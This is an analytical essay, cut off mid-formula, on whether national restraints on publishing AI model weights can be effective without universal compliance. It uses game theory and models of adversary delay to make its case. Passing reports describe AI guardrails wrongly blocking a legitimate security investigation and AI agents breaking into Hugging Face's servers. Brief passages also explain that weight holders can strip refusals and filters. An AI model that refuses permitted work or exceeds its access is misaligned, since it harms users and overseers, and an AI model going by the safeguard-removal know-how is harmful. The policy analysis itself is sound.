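# Whether restraints on releasing AI model weights can be universal when each jurisdiction enforces its own

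## What releasing weights means, and why borders matter

A trained AI model is mostly a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine what the model does with the text, images or code that a user gives it. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international panel of experts. Copying the weights costs almost nothing. Every developer therefore has to decide who may hold a copy, and some governments now want a say in that decision. But the developers are in several countries, and no government has authority over all of them.

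### Hosted models and published ones

Hosted access keeps the weights on the provider's servers. Users send requests through an app or an interface that other software can call, and get answers back. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can then download, run and modify the model. There are options in between. Some providers, for instance, let customers fine-tune a hosted model (train it further on their own examples) without giving them the weights.

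People often call open-weight models "open source", but the term usually overstates how open they are. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can use and alter the model but could not rebuild it from scratch. This hardly matters for a restraint on release, because anyone who has the weights has the capability.

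The two arrangements differ in how much the developer can still do afterwards. A provider of hosted access can check who its users are, limit how much they use and cut them off (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, *Beyond Release*, 2025). In 2026 the American developer Anthropic disclosed that people had used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It banned and reported the accounts and strengthened its safeguards. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* attributes the discovery partly to Claude running on a closed system that the company oversees.

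A developer that publishes weights gives all of this up permanently. Hugging Face, the main public library of open models, can take a file down, which deters casual users, but anyone who has saved a copy can keep it or post it elsewhere. Flaws are also harder to fix, because a host can update a model for all its users at once, while a publisher of weights can only release a new version and hope that people switch.

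Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters around them. A user of a hosted model has to get around these from outside, but someone with the weights can switch off the filters and train away the refusals for far less than the original training cost. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the usual search term for versions that no longer refuse. Adding harmful knowledge that a model never learned is harder. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering harmful material out of the training data resists later tampering about ten times better than defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities.

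Borders barely slow the spread of model weights. By Solaiman and colleagues' figures, DeepSeek v3, a large Chinese open-weight model, takes up about 1.3 terabytes, so it fits on a portable drive. Licence terms offer weak protection once a copy is abroad. Özcan and colleagues cite Meta, whose open-weight models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

Running DeepSeek v3 at full size takes eight high-end chips, which Solaiman and colleagues priced at about $256,000, not including servers. Many users of large models therefore rent machines from a cloud company or use a firm that hosts the model, and a government may have jurisdiction over either business. The smallest models derived from DeepSeek's work run on a personal computer, without any such intermediary.

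### Benefits and risks

Most of the benefits of release come from the same loss of control. An organisation that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send sensitive records to anyone else, and it can keep one version indefinitely, while a hosted model can change without notice. Researchers can study the model directly, and speakers of a minority language can adapt it to that language without first raising the money to train their own. Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) lists cost, control of data and less dependence on a few foreign providers as businesses' motives for using open models. It also notes that Canada's 2026 national strategy treats open-source AI as an alternative to such dependence.

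The fullest industry statement of the case for open weights is Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026). Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 companies among its signatories. They argued that open weights create competition among developers and cloud providers, that outside scrutiny finds flaws which closed systems hide, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Many of the signatories sell chips, computing or applications, and so benefit from cheap models. Their arguments may still be right, but nobody has measured the gains well. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight models' economic value and had to infer it from work on open-source software and open science. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* relies less on such figures and focuses mainly on the harm government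 restriction could do to innovation and liberty.

The argument against releasing weights is that nobody can then monitor or stop misuse. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. Some people worry more about biological misuse. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that a sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He therefore rejected the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei has a commercial interest too, since his company sells hosted access, and his post was partly a reply to people who had accused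 him of protecting that interest.

The central question is whether the claim about defenders holds, and the answer probably differs by field. The letter gives a good example from computer security. When AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face turned to advanced closed models for help with the investigation. The models' guardrails misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. This example doesn't extend to vaccines, because people still have to test, manufacture and distribute them however good the software is.

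Analysts call the danger that a release adds, beyond what existing models and other technologies already make possible, its marginal risk. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still treats the size of this added risk, compared with closed models, as unclear. Bateman, Baer and colleagues, a group of experts from both sides of the debate over open models, wrote in *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (July 2024) that they saw no compelling evidence that any major company had released an open model it clearly should not have. They called this judgement tentative, and models have become far more capable since. Judging each release by its marginal risk can also miss the cumulative danger, because many releases can each add a little risk and together add a lot.

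The disagreement is over whether to release the weights of the most capable models, and who decides which models those are. Almost nobody proposes withholding the weights of ordinary models. Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and the letter's signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks".

### Forms of restraint

Here, a restraint is any rule or norm that forbids, conditions or delays the release of some weights. The strictest form is a ban on publication. A ban on use is different. In July 2026, some American officials were reportedly considering whether to forbid US companies from using Chinese open-weight models, which would not have stopped anyone from publishing them. A licensing requirement is milder than a ban on publication because the developer may publish once an authority gives permission. In the United States,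 licensing would raise a constitutional question because it is unclear whether weights count as speech, as Vagle (2026) notes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*.

Bans and licences usually have a threshold that determines which models they cover. A capability threshold is based on tests of what a model can do, such as plan a cyberattack. A compute threshold is based on the amount of calculation used in training, which is easier to measure but a weaker indicator of danger. Staged delay slows release without ruling it out. The developer gives access to progressively larger groups, watches for trouble and publishes the weights last, if at all. Bateman and colleagues call such measures "precautionary friction".

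Developers can also restrain themselves. Under its safety framework, Meta undertakes not to release a model that reaches the "high" risk level. DeepSeek has published a policy with three tiers, summarised in IT之家's Chinese news report *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*. If a new model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model already available, DeepSeek may publish its weights. If it equals or beats that model but falls short of the world frontier, DeepSeek must first test it with the guardrails off and consider a staged release. If it matches or exceeds the frontier, DeepSeek withholds the weights unless it can document a sufficient margin of safety.

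In the lowest tier, DeepSeek compares its own model with models other developers have already published, so each release elsewhere raises the level below which DeepSeek may publish freely. This is reasonable because withholding a model weaker than what everyone already has protects nobody. But it also means that the least strict capable developer determines how strict the restraint is.

### Whom a state can reach

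Enforcement of rules on releasing weights is divided among states, and no state can bind every capable developer. A state can act on developers within its territory, on companies that host or distribute models there, and on its own users. But a laboratory in one country can publish a model through a platform in a second country to users in many others.

A state can best restrict a model by regulating its developer before release, because no public copies exist yet. But few states have a frontier developer to regulate. After publication, a state has to turn to hosts and users. Amodei argued that banning use by American businesses would do nothing about misuse, since bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. In August 2026, a writer in Tech Policy Press answered a similar objection by arguing that anyone who wants a banned model still has to download it from somewhere like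 Hugging Face or run it on a cloud company's servers, and that American law can reach those services. Both arguments are partly right, because pressure on hosts makes a dangerous model harder to find and more expensive to run but does little about copies on foreign servers or on somebody's own hardware.

If every country gained from restraint in proportion to what it gave up, the division into separate jurisdictions would matter less. But the gains are dispersed in two ways that are easy to confuse.

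If a government stops its developers from publishing a model that could help someone start an epidemic, people everywhere are safer, including those in countries that did nothing. But the losses all fall on that government's own country, where developers lose users and influence, and local firms and researchers can't build on the model.

Release also spreads benefits across borders. A published model reaches users in every country, most of whom contributed nothing to its training. They have good reason to welcome a straggler, meaning a developer or state that releases, or permits the release of, weights that others hold back. Governments try to win that goodwill. The Atlantic Council reports that in July 2026 President Xi Jinping presented China as a provider of international public goods in AI and urged other countries to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI. For a country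 that cannot afford to train a leading model, that offer is more attractive than a request to help enforce somebody else's restraint.

### Three meanings of "universal"

People who say that a restraint must be universal can mean different things. One is that every state has adopted the rule. This is the natural reading for a treaty, but it is too strict, because most states have no developer for the rule to bind. It is also too weak, because a state that does have one can adopt the rule without enforcing it.

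A restraint can also be universal in scope, meaning that it covers every model above some threshold, open or closed, from a large company or a small one. A single country can achieve this alone, but its law might still leave a laboratory in another country free to publish an equivalent model.

Here, a universal restraint is one that binds every developer able to release a model of the capability in question, wherever the developer is. A restraint that binds only some of them is partial. "Universal" can also mean covering every such model, and Amodei's post shows how easy the two senses are to confuse. He asks for mandatory safety testing of "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed", which describes the models covered. He then addresses who must be bound, adding that to be effective the testing "would need to be global", with the Chinese government on board.

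A restraint can be universal in this sense without a treaty among all states. If only a few countries have developers capable of producing a certain model, enforcing the rule in those countries is enough. But more countries may gain such developers. Amodei describes how distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets laboratories build much better models than their supply of chips would otherwise allow. A restraint that binds every capable developer this year can therefore miss some next year, even if no state withdraws and the rules stay the same.

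## When a restraint needs everyone to comply

Whether a restraint must bind every capable developer depends on how their separate decisions combine. Economists have studied this question for public goods, which one person can enjoy without leaving less for others and which nobody can withhold from those who did not pay. Protection from a dangerous model is a public good because one state's restraint also protects people in countries that did nothing.

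### Weakest links and best shots

In the textbook case, contributions to a public good add up, so one person's extra effort makes up for another's shortfall. With a weakest-link good, however, the amount everyone gets, X, equals the smallest contribution anyone makes. Hirshleifer wrote this as X = min(x₁, x₂, …) in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1985), a correction to his 1983 paper presenting the idea. His example was Anarchia, a low-lying island whose inhabitants each build a dyke along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke, so extra height elsewhere adds no protection. With a best-shot good, the largest single contribution determines what everyone gets.

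Publishing weights involves both weakest-link and best-shot goods. If one published model is enough to cause all the harm in question, restraint is a weakest-link good, because the least restrained developer sets everyone's level of protection. But a useful published model is a best-shot good, since one developer's effort supplies the whole world. The economist Scott Barrett, in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), gives the polio vaccines as a best-shot example. A private American foundation paid for the research with Americans in mind, and people everywhere now use the vaccines. Those who welcome open-weight models have this kind of benefit in mind, while those who fear them are concerned that one developer's release could undo everyone else's restraint.

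Barrett's *Why Cooperate?*, reviewed by Anomaly (2009), arranges global public goods by how many countries have to take part. One country is enough to divert an asteroid. Eradicating polio takes every country, since the disease can spread again from any place where it survives. Slowing climate change needs the large emitters, but Monaco and Montenegro make no real difference. Barrett covers "mutual restraint" and weakest links in separate chapters, and a restraint on releasing weights could fit either category, depending on the harm. Any country can harbour polio, but only a capable developer can produce the first copy of a dangerous model, so the restraint may depend on five countries rather than two hundred.

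Many cases fall between the pure types. Hirshleifer also gave a formula that ranks contributions from smallest to largest and gives the smallest the most weight but still counts the others. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, found that such in-between goods are common in dealings across borders. Open weights are probably among them. A second published model adds less danger than the first but may still add some, for instance because it is cheaper to run or better at a particular task.

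In *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, Brooks points out a flaw in the island story. An islander who wants more protection than the neighbours do can get it alone by building a dyke around all of his own land, including the inland boundary. On Brooks's square island with two owners, the more anxious owner builds three lengths of dyke instead of two. Together the owners build five lengths, one more than a shared sea wall would need.

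The same is true of model weights wherever a state can protect itself at home, for example by fixing the software flaws that a model could exploit. Barrett classifies preventing bioterrorism as a weakest-link problem, and he expects states to lean towards protecting themselves. Each state gets only a fraction of the worldwide benefit of prevention and can't count on the others, so it spends less on preventing an attack and more on limiting the damage, such as by stockpiling vaccines. Where protection at home is poor or slow, the jurisdiction with the weakest restraint matters as much as the lowest dyke does in Hirshleifer's example.

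### Three games between two states

Suppose two states each have one capable developer, and permitting a release gains a state 3 arbitrary units of benefit from users, influence and business for local firms. Each state's choice depends on how much harm one release does to each state and how much a second adds. In the table, the column for a single release lists the releasing state's result first, then the restrained state's.

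| Game | Harm to each state from one release | Harm to each state from two | Neither releases | One releases | Both release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm, one release enough | 10 | 10 | 0, 0 | −7, −10 | −7, −7 |
| Harm that adds up | 2 | 4 | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |
| Mild harm, one release enough | 2 | 2 | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, 1 |

When the harm is severe and one release is enough to cause it, each state does best by doing what the other does. If the other restrains, restraint gives 0 and release gives −7, the gain of 3 minus the harm of 10. If the other releases, the harm happens anyway, and a state that restrains gets −10 instead of −7. Mutual restraint and mutual release are therefore both stable. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, because neither state has a motive to cheat as long as it is sure enough that the other will restrain.

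Release gives a state −7 in every case, while restraint gives it 0 if the other state holds back and −10 if it doesn't. If q is the probability that the other state releases, restraint is worth −10q on average, which is better than −7 as long as q is below 0.7. Restraint can therefore be the better choice for a state with a single rival even if that rival will probably release. With more rivals, a release by any of them is enough to bring the −10, so the state needs more than a 30% chance that all of them hold back. If four rivals decide independently, it has to believe that each will hold back with a probability of about 74%. With nineteen rivals, the figure is about 94%.

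Experiments on games like this are somewhat encouraging. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested all three types of good and found that people left the work to others least often when the good was weakest-link and most often when it was best-shot. However, their players moved in turn, whereas a government can see which models a foreign laboratory has published but often has to guess what the laboratory will publish next.

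When each release adds to the harm, assuring a state that the other will restrain doesn't give it a reason to restrain too. A state gets 1 from releasing and 0 from restraining if the other restrains, and −1 from releasing and −2 from restraining if the other releases. Each state does better by releasing whatever the other does, yet both end up with −1 when they could have had 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and when the players meet only once, Barrett (1999) wrote, "decentralization is fatal to the collective good". States that meet repeatedly can do better, since each can hold back only as long as the other does. But a state can't take back a model it has published, so such a bargain can cover only models that haven't been published yet.

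A state that restrains alone in this game still does some good. It cuts the harm to each state from 4 to 2, which leaves the restrained state 1 worse off and the other 2 better off. Protecting the ozone layer is a practical example. Barrett reproduces the US Environmental Protection Agency's 1988 estimates of what would happen if only the United States cut its ozone-destroying chemicals. By 2050 the world would have lost 10.3% of its ozone, against 15.7% with no controls and 1.9% if every country made cuts. By 2100 the figures were 49%, 50% and 1.2%. Acting alone would have brought a long delay, but by 2100 it would have prevented almost none of the loss. Even so, the agency put the benefit to the United States at 65 times the cost.

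Depending on that ratio, harm can also add up without producing a prisoner's dilemma. If each release harmed the releasing state by 4 instead of 2, the harm would exceed the gain of 3, and each state would hold back regardless of what the other did.

The mild-harm game offers the least hope of an agreement. Each state again does better by releasing, whatever the other does, but now both end at 1, which is better than the 0 they would get from mutual restraint, so they have nothing to negotiate about. Mutual release causes a net loss only when third countries are counted. If ten other countries suffer the same harm of 2, they lose 20 while the two releasing states gain 2 between them. One state's restraint wouldn't help those countries, since the other's release would cause the full harm by itself.

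In all these games, a state restrains if the extra harm it would suffer from its own release exceeds its gain, given what others have already released. When harm is severe and one release is enough to cause it, that extra harm is 10 while everyone else holds back and 0 once somebody has released, so a single straggler can lead all the others to release. This might not happen in an in-between case. Suppose the first release does 6 of harm to each state and the second adds another 4. Each state then does better to restrain even after the other has released (−6, against −7 if it releases too). Measuring how much danger a second, similar model adds is therefore worthwhile, because that can determine whether other states follow a straggler.

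### When one state's restraint is decisive

A state's restraint is decisive when everyone else is holding back and its choice alone determines whether the harm happens. A state in that position restrains if its share of the avoided harm exceeds the gain it gives up, or sH > g, where H is the harm to the whole world, s is the state's share of that harm, and g is the state's gain from release.

The condition can fail even for a very harmful model when the benefits of restraint are spread across many states. Suppose release causes the world 100 units of harm and gains the releasing state 3. A state that would suffer a tenth of the harm loses 10 by releasing, so it restrains, as in the severe-harm game. A state that would suffer a fiftieth loses only 2, so it releases, and the world loses 100 for a gain of 3. The two cases differ only in how much of the harm falls on the state that decides.

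Barrett uses the same test for goods that one country could supply alone. If the country that benefits most would gain more than the whole cost, it will probably make sure the good is supplied. For disease eradication, he asks whether the last country with the disease would eliminate it once every other country had. If that country would gain on balance, eradication only requires coordination; otherwise, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. The equivalent question for weights is whether the state with the last unrestrained developer would hold back once everyone else had.

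The campaign to eradicate smallpox nearly failed even though the benefits were large. In the figures Barrett cites, eradication was worth about $150 million a year to the United States alone, while all international assistance for it totaled $98 million. Voluntary contributions were still "miserly", which Barrett blames less on bad incentives than on governments not understanding how much they stood to gain. This is a discouraging precedent for AI, because the size of the harm is much more disputed than the cost of smallpox vaccination ever was.

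The record is worse when the benefits fall mostly on other countries. Barrett cites an estimate that in 2000 only 10% of global research funds went to the 90% of the disease burden that affects the world's poorest people. Countries with laboratories had little to gain from vaccines against diseases their own people did not catch.

The condition predicts what a state will do, which may not be what it should do. A state that ignores harm abroad will probably ignore benefits abroad as well. Suppose a release would do 100 units of harm worldwide but bring 150 units of benefit to people in other countries. A state that bears a tenth of the harm and gains 3 units will withhold the model, and the world will be worse off. Anomaly makes a related criticism of Barrett's book, which at one point treats a global ban on therapeutic cloning as a public good. In Anomaly's view, the term should apply only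 to outcomes that everyone can readily recognise as beneficial, whatever their moral commitments. Preventing engineered pandemics clearly qualifies. A restraint on models that poorer countries want to build on may not, and calling it a public good doesn't settle the disagreement with those countries.

### The number of developers and the unilateralist's curse

Suppose five developers could release a certain model, and each does so with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The chance that nobody releases it is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. With twenty developers, each just as likely to release it as before, the chance falls to 0.9²⁰, or 0.12. For a 90% chance that none of the twenty releases it, each developer's probability of release would have to be about 0.005.

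Honest error, even without greed, can lead a developer to release a model that it should have withheld. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine N agents who all care only about the common good. Any one of them can take a step that affects everybody. Each estimates the step's value, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If each agent has probability p of wrongly judging a harmful step to be good, the probability that at least one takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

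In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, the step's true value is −1 and the errors in agents' estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One agent then gets the sign wrong about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%, and on the same assumptions it is about 97% with twenty. The most optimistic estimate decides the outcome, and the highest estimate tends to rise with the number of agents. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

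One of their remedies is to defer to existing laws and institutions. This can work within a country, because one regulator's judgement replaces those of many developers. They concede that it recreates the problem between countries, because the state that thinks best of an action is the most likely to allow it. If every country had a careful licensing authority, fewer parties would decide independently than if laboratories were unregulated, but the most permissive authority would still set the level of restraint.

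The unilateralist's curse can also prevent a restraint from being adopted. Bostrom and colleagues include cases in which any one party can spoil a joint project, such as a treaty that takes effect only if every signatory ratifies it. If a restraint on releasing weights required the consent of every capable state, one government that underestimated the danger could block it.

Agents can reduce the curse without talking to each other. A developer that knows three others could publish the same model should estimate the value of publishing on the assumption that the other three have decided against it. In a worked example, Bostrom and colleagues find that an agent should act only if its estimate is above zero when it is alone, 0.54 when there are two agents, and about 1 when there are four. This is good advice for agents who act out of goodwill, as the paper assumes. A company with competitors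 has reason to resist it, because a developer that raises its threshold leaves the market to those that don't. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) note that self-interested agents can also go wrong by taking a step that is good for them and bad for everyone else.

Having many deciders also has an advantage. Suppose a release would be good, with a true value of +1. A single world authority with the same margin of error would wrongly forbid it about 16% of the time, whereas five independent developers would all withhold it only about once in 10,000 cases. A majority vote among the five would be wrong about 3% of the time, whether the release was good or bad. This low error rate is why majority voting does well in Bostrom and colleagues' model. It also matters who decides under a universal restraint, because one that follows a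 single cautious regulator would stop many releases that would leave the world better off.

Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge a historical objection to their principle, that much progress came from people who acted against the judgement of their peers. By that principle, Daniel Ellsberg should perhaps not have leaked the Pentagon Papers. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, starts from this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by suggesting that successes may simply be more memorable than failures, and that earlier generations may have been so deferential that some extra unilateralism did them good. As an example of a failure, they cite Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 for hunting. The case closely resembles a release of weights, because the rabbits multiplied and nobody could recall them. But one bad case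 doesn't show how often unilateral releases do more good than harm.

### Why judgements move together

Real developers don't decide independently. They read much of the same research, run similar tests, and watch each other's releases. Under DeepSeek's policy, described above, what the company may publish depends on what others have already published. Developers also borrow each other's methods. *Geopolitical Considerations*, an analysis by the American telecommunications agency NTIA, cites a comment that leading Chinese laboratories had used the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama models to train their own. Similar models are likely to pass or fail the same tests.

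The number of developers matters less when their judgements are correlated. If they always reach the same verdict, twenty developers are no riskier than one, and the chance of no release stays at 0.9. More realistically, suppose their judgements are only partly correlated. The shared evidence looks alarming 80% of the time, and each developer then releases with probability 0.02. The other 20% of the time it looks reassuring, and the probability is 0.42. Each developer still releases 10% of the time on average, but the chance that nobody does is now 0.74 with five developers and 0.53 with twenty, compared with 0.59 and 0.12 when they decided independently. Multiplying probabilities as if developers decided independently can therefore badly overstate the danger, though in this example more developers still make a release more likely.

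Good shared evidence is therefore valuable, because a test that every developer trusts can lead twenty of them to hold back without a treaty. But if the test misses a danger, nearly all of them may release their weights, and a vote won't catch the error because the voters have all seen the same misleading result.

Sometimes one developer publishes its model weights and the rest then see no point in holding back. Their releases add to the harm unless the first has already done all of it. Fear of being last can also cause the first release, because in the assurance problem a state that expects its rival to publish does better to publish too. Even an unfounded rumour about a rival's plans could therefore lead a state to publish first.

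### When universality is necessary

For a restraint to achieve nothing unless everyone complies, several conditions must all hold. The model released by a developer who doesn't comply must be an adequate substitute for the one withheld, copying it must be free, and a single release must be enough to cause all the harm the restraint is meant to prevent. Several developers must also be capable of such a release, and there must be no authority over all of them. Often at least one of these conditions fails, and what a partial restraint can achieve depends on which ones do.

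Whether another model is an adequate substitute depends on the user. A company that wants a model to summarise documents can switch to a slightly weaker one and hardly notice, while someone attempting a difficult attack may need the ability that the weaker model lacks. As long as such a gap remains, withholding the better model prevents some misuse even though other models are freely available. If the gap closes after a year, the restraint has delayed that misuse by a year. In a comment that NTIA cites, the American research organisation RAND similarly argued that anyone trying to control open models should consider which foreign actors could re-create equally capable ones.

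Copying the weights is easy, but obtaining and using them can be harder. NTIA notes that a country which prohibits open weights while others allow them would have to restrict certain websites to keep its citizens from using models published elsewhere. Some people will get around such blocks, but each state that adds an obstacle deters some users and so prevents some of the harm, even if other states do nothing.

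Whether one release is enough to defeat a restraint depends on the kind of harm. A single engineered epidemic could be a catastrophe wherever the model came from. Fraud and routine hacking grow with the number of users and the variety of tools, so a second or third model is likely to make them worse, and every developer that holds back does some good. States may still be unwilling to restrain their developers, for the reasons that produce the prisoner's dilemma. But a partial restraint is worth having in this case, and one party's failure to comply is a poor reason to abandon it.

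If only one developer can produce a model, it can withhold the weights without anyone else's cooperation. Its home state doesn't need a treaty to restrict release either, provided that the state would suffer enough of the harm for restriction to be in its interest. If two or three developers can produce the model, an agreement among their home states is enough until other developers catch up.

The last condition fails if one state has power over every capable developer, because they are all subject to its law or all depend on something it controls. An ordinary national statute would then be universal in effect. The state could also deal with the prisoner's dilemma as states do at home, by punishing those who break the rule. As Barrett stresses, there is no world government to punish states, so an agreement between them has to give each one a reason to comply. Sometimes the terms of the agreement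 can provide that reason, for instance by making trade with members depend on joining.

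## How much delay a partial restraint buys

A partial restraint can delay the spread of a capability even if it can't contain it for good. The usual objection is that such a restraint is futile because somebody else will release a similar model anyway. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, thinks that restrictions in any single jurisdiction are unlikely to contain weights, because weights are so easy to copy and move across borders. He may well be right, but the objection succeeds only if the delay isn't worth its drawbacks, either because it is too short or because it affects the wrong people.

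### What a release adds

The objection starts from the sound principle of judging a release by its marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turns this principle into a six-step method. An analyst identifies a threat and the people behind it, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst next weighs the evidence that open models increase that risk, assesses how easily defenders could respond, and states what remains uncertain.

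They applied the method to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They also worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long had such tools and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models let people without any skill make pictures of a particular person on an ordinary laptop, and the defences were poor.

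The first of those judgements now looks dated. It depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and on the balance between attack and defence not changing dramatically. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) notes that by 2026 the UK AI Security Institute had tested a model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, that could carry out a simulated multi-step network intrusion from start to finish.

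Marginal risk also depends on the baseline. OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on hands-on biological knowledge and troubleshooting, and open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The closed model is a weak baseline because OpenAI can monitor its users and cut them off, so the comparison with the Chinese models, which anyone could already download, matters more.

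For the same reason, it is risky to scale scrutiny by a model's distance from the closed frontier, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes. A model well below that frontier might still be the strongest one people can run without supervision. The framework also acknowledges that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with any baseline.

Kapoor and colleagues' method covers a single point in time, whereas the futility objection is usually about the future. Shevlane and Dafoe came closer to addressing that objection in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) with the concept of counterfactual possession, the extent to which attackers and defenders would have obtained the same knowledge without publication. Publication did almost no harm if an attacker would have had the knowledge the next day, but it may have done a lot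 if that would have taken three years.

### Waiting for a substitute

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a preprint, builds a model around these waiting times with three groups of users. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute when a developer withholds an AI model. They might steal the weights, distil a hosted model, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign release. Opportunistic adversaries act only when a tool is easy to get. Distributed defenders are the many independent organisations and software maintainers who would use the AI model for protection.

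Whether a substitute is good enough depends on the task, so one release can end the delay for people who want a tool that finds software flaws but not for those who want one that breaks into networks on its own.

Commey assumes that waiting times are exponential, so an actor who still has no substitute is equally likely to get one in the next week however long the wait has lasted. With a rate of λ per year, the average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of still waiting after t years is e^(−λt). In his baseline, adversaries have a rate of 0.95 and wait 1.05 years on average, while defenders have a rate of 0.70 and wait 1.43 years. He presents these numbers as illustrations rather than estimates.

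His first proposition compares how long each group has the capability if the developer withholds the model, with later years counting for less. For a discount rate r, the expected discounted time with access is

λ / (r(λ + r)).

The baseline discount rate is 0.35, so adversaries get 0.95 / (0.35 × 1.30) = 2.09 discounted years and defenders get 0.70 / (0.35 × 1.05) = 1.90. Withholding therefore gives adversaries an advantage of 0.18 discounted years. Adversaries have an advantage if and only if they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

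Immediate release would give both groups the maximum access of 1/r, or 2.86. Withholding reduces this by 0.77 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders. The claim that withholding mainly delays defenders rests on the difference between these losses, which at these values is only 0.18, much smaller than either loss.

A second proposition concerns a single future date. If the model would be equally useful to both groups, release adds to each group's expected capability in proportion to e^(−λt), the chance that the group would otherwise still lack the model at that date. After one year at the baseline rates, that chance is 0.39 for adversaries and 0.50 for defenders, so release adds more for defenders. But the order can reverse, as in one of Commey's counterexamples, where adversaries have a rate of 0.2 and defenders 1.5, and release adds about 3.7 times as much to adversaries' expected capability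 as to defenders'.

### Closing one route at a time

An adversary with several routes to a substitute needs only one of them to open. If the routes are independent and each opens at a constant rate, the average wait for the first to open is 1 divided by the sum of the rates. This formula can be used to calculate how much delay is lost when one jurisdiction lags behind the others.

The rates in this example are invented, not Commey's. Suppose domestic laboratories would release a model of the relevant capability at a rate of 1.0 per year and foreign laboratories at 0.7, while theft and all other routes together add 0.25.

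| Releases under restraint | Combined rate per year | Average wait for adversaries | Chance they still lack the capability after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.95 | 0.51 years | 14% |
| Domestic only | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 39% |
| Domestic and foreign | 0.25 | 4 years | 78% |

In this example, domestic restraint doubles the wait even though the foreign laboratories carry on as before, so it is not futile. But it gains only about half a year, while restraining the foreign laboratories as well gains almost three more. The foreign laboratories add more only because they stop second. If they had held back first, the wait would have gone from 0.51 to 0.8 years, and the domestic laboratories would then have added the other 3.2. Whoever stops last adds the most delay, because closing a route matters more when few others are open.

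A state's restraint is therefore worth more when other states restrain releases too. This is a milder version of the assurance problem in the previous section, where restraint was worth nothing unless the other side did the same.

The delay gained when the last holdout joins the restraint depends heavily on theft. If theft and the other routes had a rate of 1.0 per year instead of 0.25, the three waits would be 0.37, 0.59 and 1 year, and restraining the foreign laboratories would add only about five months. States that negotiate over releases while their laboratories guard weights badly would gain little delay.

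Discounting also narrows the differences between the three cases. At Commey's discount rate, the discounted time without the capability, 1/(λ + r), is 0.43, 0.77 and 1.67 years. Removing the last straggler still adds more time than the first step did, but the ratio between the two gains falls from more than five to less than three.

The sum also treats each rate as fixed, but adversaries who lose one route may try harder at another. If they doubled their efforts at theft after open releases ended, and this raised the rate from 0.25 to 0.5, the average wait would fall from four years to two. Commey lets adversaries choose how hard to try, and they try harder when access is worth more to them. But he works out each actor's effort separately and leaves the response to tighter restrictions for later work.

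Releases fit a constant rate only roughly. If a laboratory reliably catches up after eight months, the delay can last no longer than that, whereas a constant rate would leave some chance of a two-year wait. A measured lag between closed and open models, such as the UK AI Security Institute's four to seven months for cyber capabilities, also doesn't give the rate at which any particular adversary gets a usable substitute.

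### When delay is worth having

Commey's third proposition finds how fast adversaries must be before broad release beats controlled access, by which he means hosting the model or giving it only to approved users. It applies to a simplified version of the model in which harm rises in proportion to capability. Let V be the total discounted harm that sophisticated adversaries would do if they had the model from the first day. Let B be everything else that release changes, on balance: the benefits to ordinary users and defenders, minus opportunistic misuse and losses that nobody can reverse. If adversaries find substitutes at rate a, delaying them averts harm of V × r/(a + r), and control is better as long as this exceeds B. The two are equal when

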